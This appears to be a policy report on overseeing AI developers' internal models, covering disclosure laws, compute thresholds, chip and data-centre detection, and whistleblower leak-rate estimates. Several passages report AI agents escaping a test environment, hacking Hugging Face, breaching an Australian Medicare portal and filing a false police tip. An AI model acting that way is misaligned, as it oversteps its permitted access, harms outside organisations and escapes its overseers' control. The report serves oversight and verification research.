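The third weakness is that regulators often lack the facts they need to tell whether they are entitled to information about a model. Whether a law covers a model may depend on how much computation the developer used or what employees do with the model, and only the developer has those facts if the model is kept in-house. The federal bill would let officials demand almost anything from a covered developer, but they would first have to know which developers to ask. New York's register partly solves this problem by naming the developers, though it does not list their internal models, and California has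 no register.

Neither state law gives regulators an independent technical way to check that a company's summary is accurate, let alone that it includes every important model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power plants, where US inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose plans and results companies must submit before and during testing.

### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of compute triggers

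An incident in July 2026 exposed these weaknesses. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

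The two companies have since proposed different changes to the law. In August OpenAI asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. In December Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued that the incident had fallen outside the law because the law relied on the 10^26 threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The proposals are compatible, and if both companies are right, lowering the compute threshold without covering models under test would leave a similar attack unreported.

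Kaplan reported that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used considerably less computation than that, and some advanced the frontier, so the trigger can miss important models. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26, since the company's statement covered only "most" models.

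The overestimates by outsiders that Kaplan described could also give a watchdog false confidence. Suppose a research group estimates that a model took 2 × 10^26 operations, when the true figure is 6 × 10^25. The group will assume that California's law covers the model and that someone is checking it. Only the developer knows that the model is below the threshold.

Any fixed threshold will also cover less over time if developers learn to do more with the same computation. Suppose the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 next year, which is California's threshold, and about 10^25 two years after that. McCandlish says that algorithms account for much of recent progress, and he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving them.

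Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which the EU also uses for its extra duties. McCandlish expects this to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he cannot see competitors' data. A lower threshold would also mean more models to supervise, because a developer can reach 10^25 operations with a tenth of the chips needed to reach 10^26 in the same time.

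OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure closer to ability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

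Kaplan welcomed the data but showed that loss can rank models in the wrong order. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, where a higher score is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference, because it can greatly improve a model without changing that loss. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure or respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. He would test models' capabilities after training, test directly whether they can evade monitoring, measure how much AI is speeding up research, and base outside auditors at the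 company.

Capability tests are closer than compute to what regulators care about, but testers need access to the model, and outsiders cannot request access to a model they don't know exists. A law could still use compute as a first filter by requiring companies to list every model above a fairly low compute threshold, including internal ones. Regulators could then use tests to decide which models need closer attention.

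### How long disclosure has taken

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was at least two months and possibly more than three. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

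Anthropic took two months to detect and report a smaller incident. In July its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Both delays were several times longer than the 15 days California allows for the incidents its law covers. But a legal deadline might not have shortened them much. If a company takes seven weeks to notice what its model did and one week to report it, a deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the last week. To shorten the first seven weeks, a regulator would have to require better monitoring or more frequent checks of old activity logs. It would also need to define incidents broadly enough to include ones with minor effects.

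These cases are a poor guide to the usual delay because they include only incidents that have been disclosed. Suppose companies disclose half of all incidents after two months and the rest after two years. Someone who looked back after six months would find only the quick disclosures and conclude that two months was typical. Both incidents also involved an outside organisation, which had some chance of noticing. If a model tampers with an experiment inside its developer's own systems, no outsider has a log of it.

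Publicity about one incident may help reveal others. Constantin reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. CNA reported that by mid-September outside researchers had identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. A watchdog can therefore ask every major developer to search its records whenever one of them reports a new kind of failure.

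### What companies could disclose, to whom and when

Existing laws require summaries of the risks from internal use but leave companies to decide most of what goes into them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific questions for companies to answer. These questions cover any model that a company uses for important work on its research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Stix and colleagues' definition covers models available only within the company, so it would leave out a public model that also helps to train its successor.

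The questions cover what internal models can do, how employees use them, which safeguards apply and who is responsible. Some require numbers, such as the share of the company's internal AI use that runs on these models or the approximate number of employees with access. Others cover how long models typically work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and which uses the company prohibits.

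For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they think offer large benefits at little cost. A company would describe:

- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safety measures it applies to them;
- which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond;
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and by what methods.

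The last of these would show how much of the work that produces the next model is still checked by people. A company could truthfully report that it has a review policy even if human experts look at only 5% of changes.

Companies would publish a high-level summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to adding a section to each new product's system card, since a company can use a model internally for months without releasing anything. They also discuss a proposal to match the length of each report to the change in risk, so that a company whose models had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its previous report.

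Publishing this information has risks. Details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, and news of a sudden shift of computing capacity towards internal research could prompt competitors to speed up their own. A company that must publish bad findings may also look less hard for them. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce the first two risks, but a company might still avoid looking for problems it would have to report.

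Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because written statements can later be used against them. That deterrent depends on the truth eventually becoming known, which is least likely for a model used only inside the company. Visits by outside evaluators would help. In 2026 four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest in-house models for a joint risk assessment. Outside tests of companies' monitoring have also found weaknesses.

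Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at once, but gave this lower priority than questions about how the models are used and monitored. It may deserve higher priority for a watchdog worried about missing models. A regulator with a numbered list of models can notice when one disappears, ask an evaluator to look for unlisted ones, or compare the list with what an insider reports. Companies would have to compile this list anyway to answer the other questions, and Charnock and colleagues expect this initial work to account for much of the cost.

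Some recent proposals would go beyond written reports. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, and for independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. This would give evaluators time to examine the model before its most consequential internal use, if the company told them when training finished.

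California may act first. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the recommendations that followed would put every major AI company under continuing oversight by independent evaluators and let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to AI-run AI research. To enforce such a cap, the state would need to know how companies divide their computing capacity, including capacity that doesn't serve customers. The recommendations were not yet law in early December 2026, and the legislature was due to return on December 7.

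## Searching for AI projects that nobody has declared

Disclosure rules cannot help with a project whose developer the watchdog has never heard of. To find one, a watchdog has to look for what any sizable AI project needs: chips, a building with power and cooling, and people to buy and run the equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements by controlling chips in *How to Catch a GPU*. Enforcers would have to check what monitored chips are doing, bring newly made chips under monitoring and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The proposals give the most detail on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared chips will break down first as projects get smaller. An inspector can check a known chip whether it is one of ten or one of 100,000,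 but a small unknown site gives far fewer signs of its existence than a large one.

### Counting the chips

The search can start from an estimate of the world's total output of advanced AI chips, because very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. An undeclared project therefore has to get its chips, directly or through middlemen, from factories whose output outsiders can estimate.

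Epoch AI makes such estimates. It works out total sales from chip makers' earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage, then divides them among owners using company disclosures and news of large purchases, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. From this work Koopmanschap and Barten took a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. (The figures are actually in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.)

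Tracing can account for this much because a few companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents not traced to a particular company, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to owners including smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

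They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because the largest known AI data centre by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The chip count therefore rules out little more than a secret site bigger than the largest known one. Much of the missing million probably belongs to ordinary buyers who had no reason to announce their purchases.

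A secret project could also use chips with a known owner. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the customer, and its ownership figures do not show which country the chips are in. The figures are also estimates of company totals, so they may not show that a chip has left the company that bought it.

Smuggling shows how large that last problem can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI first added up the chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a central estimate of about 530,000. The biggest unknown in this method is the share of smuggling that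 investigators detect, which Epoch AI could only place between 10% and 80%. It also estimated sales on the Chinese grey market from the number of vendors and the amount each sold, which gave a central estimate of about 700,000.

A watchdog can sometimes find a gap by comparing what a company has bought with what is on its premises. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. These figures do not show where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of them reached China.

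Despite these gaps, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than trying to detect secret data centres. But tracking new chips from the factory does not locate the millions already sold.

### Finding the buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The 15% appears to come from an earlier count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave the same share when the database covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the share at 26% on 31 March 2026, when the total was 20.2 million.

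The share reached 44% in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% in December, when the database covered 96 sites. It rose mainly because Epoch AI examined more places, including a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The low early figure was therefore due more to limited searching than to the limits of satellites.

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a site can hold, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It used a model to estimate a cooling capacity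 of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. The number of chips at a site is roughly the electrical power supplied for computing divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the supporting equipment.

Recognising a data centre is easier than finding one. Epoch AI identified Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in the area. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding sites from scratch and better at following construction at a known address. Aerial photographs are also useful for monitoring known sites. In April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis, more than twice the 15 in its permits.

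### Why small sites are hard to see

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, the power that about 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building can be only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

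A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and usually has air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or the ground that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. An installation with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. A steady 10 MW load is large enough for an electricity company to notice, and relatively few data centres draw that much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power steadily, so a watchdog would still have to find out what the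 electricity was for. At 1 MW it would also have to rule out large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kilowatts (kW) it would have to rule out millions of ordinary American businesses.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program detected every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. But a program that detected half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in 16. Clymer's sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

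A real search could also do worse than Clymer's test. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Some large sites also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI warns that its database may miss sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity.

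Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection this way.

### Following purchases and people

Purchase records can reveal projects far too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for purchases of restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. This method depends on contracts appearing in public records, so it would work less well for a private company.

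Governments can see more than researchers can. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres. Banks could also report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering.

Published trade statistics can show that goods are missing, but not who has them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but a gap of more than $3 billion is worth investigating. If investigators catch one regular smuggler, the smuggler's records may expose years of earlier shipments.

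Finding a project by looking for its staff is harder. A watchdog could track where specialised researchers work, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include this method. If several experts in training large models joined a company with no products, the watchdog would have a reason to examine it, though new companies often hire before they have anything to sell. Smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they also leave less of this evidence.

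### Research that needs only a few chips

A large training run needs many chips for weeks or months, but a secret project may instead be looking for a better way to train models. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) investigated how much computing power such research takes. He listed 36 innovations that developers had used in the main training stage of Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail.

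For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to add up the operations needed to train every model in the paper's experiments and to note the combined speed of the chips. He could then count how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a given limit on computing power.

About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Another nine innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculations. Some of these still needed many chips for short tests.

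The data behind the eight-chip result are incomplete. Barnett gives a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 13 or 14 of those 23 fit within eight H100s. None of the 23 is from 2024. The speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year, and the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

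But an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model. Barnett acknowledges that testing an innovation at scale may take much more computing power than inventing it, and that only some of the papers include such tests. His figures also leave out unpublished failed experiments. Gregory Allen similarly noted in testimony to the US House science committee that the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3 covered only the final, successful run and not the hundreds of experiments before it. A team with eight chips might therefore find a promising idea without being able to show that it matters for the most powerful models.

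If so, a watchdog that missed the original experiment would have another chance when the team tried the idea at scale. But that test may still be fairly small. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better than DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek's reported figure is right, which some people doubt, about 2,000 chips could have completed its final run in two months, drawing roughly 2 MW, well below the 10 MW limit for satellites.

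Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so future tests may need even fewer chips. A developer could also run the test in a data centre that the watchdog already knows about, leaving no new site to find.

### A 100,000-chip site and an eight-chip experiment

Suppose an unknown company trains a model at a new site with 100,000 H100s, and a small team tests a new training method on eight H100s in an office. Neither group announces its work or tries to hide it.

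| What a watchdog could look for | 100,000-chip site | Eight-chip experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the million H100-equivalents that may stay unaccounted for | 10% | Less than 0.001% |
| Approximate cost | $3.8 billion for the whole site, at Epoch AI's average cost per megawatt | $240,000 for the chips, at the average price in C4ADS's figures |
| Power use | About 100 MW | About 8 kW |
| Signs outside the building | Large cooling equipment, generators and probably a substation | None that distinguish it from other offices |
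| Time to reach 10^25 operations at a third of peak speed | Less than two days | About 60 years |

The watchdog has several chances to notice the large site. A permit application might mention the generators, an electricity company might ask about the load, or a satellite image might show the cooling equipment.

The same search would reveal almost nothing about the office. Even if the watchdog had the chip seller's records, the team would be one small customer among many, and if it rented the chips, it would not appear in those records. Finding nothing would therefore be good evidence that no 100,000-chip site exists, but hardly any evidence against an eight-chip experiment. Some proposed rules would still apply to very small sites. A 2025 treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of sites with more capacity than 16 H100 chips.

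After finding the large site, the watchdog would still need someone to explain what was happening inside. An engineer could say who was renting the chips, whether they were training a model or serving customers, and whether tests had found anything dangerous. An accountant or shipping clerk might know where a missing batch of chips had gone.

In the eight-chip case, the watchdog would need an insider to tell it that the experiment existed. Hundreds of people might help build and run the large site, although many would know only that it was a data centre. Perhaps four people would know about the office experiment, and if one reported it, the other three could easily guess who it was.

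## Estimating whether insiders will report a secret project

The chance that at least one insider reports a project depends on how many people know about it and how likely each of them is to speak. A watchdog can roughly guess how many people know from the project's size. How likely each is to speak is harder to estimate, because people who discover wrongdoing and keep quiet rarely leave a record.

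### What known whistleblowers have in common

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers to learn what moves people to report. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a group in Washington that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent an hour and a half to three hours on each, filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards. Where the facts were unclear, they gave a range. For example, 17 of the 30 had suffered retaliation and another three might have, so they put the retaliation rate at 57 to 67%.

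Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 90% were insiders, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge. Just 27% had a financial motive, though only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half reported inside their organisation first, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. A company may therefore know about a complaint long before a watchdog does.

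These figures describe only people who reported, so they cannot show what made them do it. Suppose 1,000 people discover wrongdoing and 30 report it, 26 of them for moral reasons. If 870 of the 1,000 had moral objections, about 3% of them reported, the same rate as among everyone else, so moral objections made no difference. If only 300 had moral objections, about 9% of them reported, compared with 0.6% of the others, so moral objections mattered a great deal. The data on the 30 whistleblowers would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would also need to know how many of the 970 who kept quiet had moral objections. Beri and Baker recognised the problem and collected some information on silent colleagues, but it was too sparse to publish.

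Beri and Baker's sample also contains only successful and famous cases. They attribute the low share of whistleblowers who sought anonymity (13%) partly to the lists they used, since an anonymous source is less likely to become well known. Retaliation may be overrepresented because a dismissal or a death threat makes a case more newsworthy. With only 30 cases, the true share with a financial motive could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, even if the sample were representative.

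### How corporate fraud comes to light

Another approach is to start with the wrongdoing and ask who exposed it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept cases against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed those that courts had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million or that looked weak for other reasons. This left 216 alleged frauds.

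For each fraud case, the three economists read about 800 news articles to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it. A research assistant and at least one of the economists classified every case separately, and the economists classified them all again a year later. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's managers or board brought the fraud to light.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
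|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Dyck and colleagues looked for whoever first set each scandal in motion, which can give a different answer from a list of famous whistleblowers. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whom many people think of as the whistleblower. They may have missed some employees, since a journalist who seemed to discover a fraud alone could have had a secret tip from inside.

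Employees ranked first in the table, even though many suffered for reporting. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower's name did not become public. Of the employees who were named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many said they would not report again.

The 17% is a share of exposed frauds only, so it is not the chance that an employee will expose a particular fraud. Secret AI research also differs from fraud at a listed company, which must publish accounts that analysts and short sellers can study. Fewer outsiders could detect a secret AI project, so insiders would probably reveal a larger share of the projects that come to light, but a smaller share of all projects might come to light.

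### How the number of insiders changes the odds

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Let *N* be the number of people who know and *q* the probability that each of them reports the project within a year. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − *q*. If they decide independently, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one report within the year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

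| People who know | Chance of a report within a year if *q* is 0.1% | Chance of a report within a year if *q* is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

For a small group of *N* insiders, each with a chance *q* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is close to *N* times *q*. A project with 50 insiders is therefore about as likely to stay secret for five years if *q* is 0.1% as for one year if *q* is 0.5%. A watchdog cannot choose how many people a company tells, but legal protection or payment might raise *q*.

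The watchdog can use the same numbers to work out how much to infer when nobody reports anything. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of having a secret project, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. If 1,000 people would know about such a project and *q* is 0.1%, a year without a report lowers the chance to 3.9%. If only 50 people would know, the chance falls only to 9.6%, so the watchdog has learned very little.

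### Leak rates in exposed conspiracies

The yearly rate of 0.1% is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real one in order to test whether a hoax such as a faked moon landing could stay secret. He used three scandals:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years;
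- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years;
- misleading forensic work at the FBI, which came to light about six years after the bureau knew of the problems.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated how likely each person must have been to leak in a given year. He got about 0.0004% for both the NSA, using 30,000 people, and Tuskegee, using 6,700. For the FBI, using 500 people, he got 0.0245%. With these rates, the simple formula gives a project with 1,000 insiders a 0.4% to 22% chance of being exposed each year, well below the 63% in the table.

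Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts, which make the rates look low. The NSA figure is the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation would give a rate 100 times higher, or about 0.04%. Grimes also used only secrets that came out, which makes the rates look high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many conspiracies have succeeded, and including them would lower the rate. Which error is larger is unclear.

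Grimes also used a slightly different formula. He treated 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is his version of *q*, as the average number of exposures in a year, and gave the chance of exposure within *t* years as 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]). The two formulas nearly agree for small groups, but his never gives more than a 63% chance in the first year, however many people know. With 1,000 insiders and a rate of 0.1%, his formula gives 47% for the first year, while the simple formula gives 63%.

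Readers found a more serious mistake in how Grimes modeled groups that shrink over time. On the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the chance that a secret had already come out sometimes fell as the years passed, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation and noted that his conclusions still stood because they relied on groups of constant size. Another reader in the same exchange doubted that anyone could estimate a general rate from three cases when the rate in one was more than 50 times higher than in the others.

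Hagen's other criticisms matter more for a watchdog. The philosopher M Dentith objects that none of the people who exposed the three scandals had been conspirators, and Hagen replies that they at least worked inside the institutions concerned. So *N* should include everyone in a position to find out, such as a systems administrator who can see the files of a project she does not work on. Hagen also notes that a leak does not always expose a secret, whereas in Grimes's model a single leak is enough. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the problems became public.

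### When insiders do not decide independently

Both formulas assume that each person decides independently, an assumption that Grimes's later article *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* states explicitly. But colleagues share managers, hear the same justifications and watch what happens to anyone who complains.

Suppose there are ten secret projects, each with 1,000 informed people. At nine of them, nobody would ever report. At the tenth, each person has a 1% chance of reporting within a year. The average across the projects is 0.1%, so the simple formula predicts that about six of the ten will come to light. In fact, only the tenth can, and it almost certainly will. When colleagues tend to think alike, adding more of them raises the chance of a report by less than the formula predicts.

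The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how far real behaviour can differ from the formula's prediction. Wellerstein (2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*) calculated that about half a million people worked on it during the Second World War, with 125,310 employed at its peak. If 0.1% of that peak workforce had reported the project each year, there would have been about 125 reports a year. Yet no German or Japanese spy penetrated the project, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

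The official history of the Manhattan Project records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That is about one for every 320 workers. Most of these leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

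In March 1944 the Cleveland Press printed a much more revealing story by its columnist John Raper, who had been on holiday in New Mexico. He described a guarded city at Los Alamos, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and mentioned reports of huge explosions. But he thought the most interesting theory was that Oppenheimer was building a beam to stop aircraft engines. Censors prevented a follow-up in Time magazine, and the Axis powers seem to have done nothing with Raper's article. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, concludes that luck helped keep the project secret.

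The Manhattan Project's secrecy also depended heavily on compartmentalization. Managers told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, although senior scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work more freely, according to the Nuclear Museum. Most of the half million people involved therefore could not have revealed the project's purpose even if they had wanted to. Those who did know it mostly had no wish to reveal it, which the official history attributes largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers fighting the war, more than to the threat of punishment.

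The Soviet Union learned much more about the Manhattan Project than Germany did, mainly because it could appeal to Americans who sympathised with its ideology. A handful of people with different loyalties gave away information that hundreds of thousands of other workers had not. An average leak rate for the whole workforce would have predicted neither Germany's failure nor the Soviet Union's success.

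A watchdog can adjust the formula for leaks that have no effect by multiplying *q* by the chance that a report reaches someone who understands it and can act. If 1,000 people know about the project, *q* is 0.1% and only one report in five reaches such a person, the yearly chance of exposure falls from 63% to 18%.

### Who would know at an AI company

An AI company can divide knowledge in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people help to build and run a model, but only 50 know what it can do and how the company uses it. If each of those 50 has a 0.1% chance of making a useful report within a year, the chance of at least one report is 5%, compared with 63% if all 1,000 knew. Some of these barriers exist for good reasons. Stix and colleagues, for example, want companies to limit which employees can use their most powerful internal models. This would make misuse and theft harder but also reduce the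 number of potential witnesses.

Compartments can also keep insiders from realizing that anything is wrong. A company might train a model above a legal threshold and leave it off its declaration to the regulator. The engineers would know that the model exists but may assume that the lawyers declared it. The lawyers would know what they declared but may never have heard of the model. Perhaps five people would know both facts. If the company had to show its technical staff the list of declared models, any engineer who had worked on the missing one could notice the omission. That might raise *N* from five to several hundred, even if no one became more willing to report.

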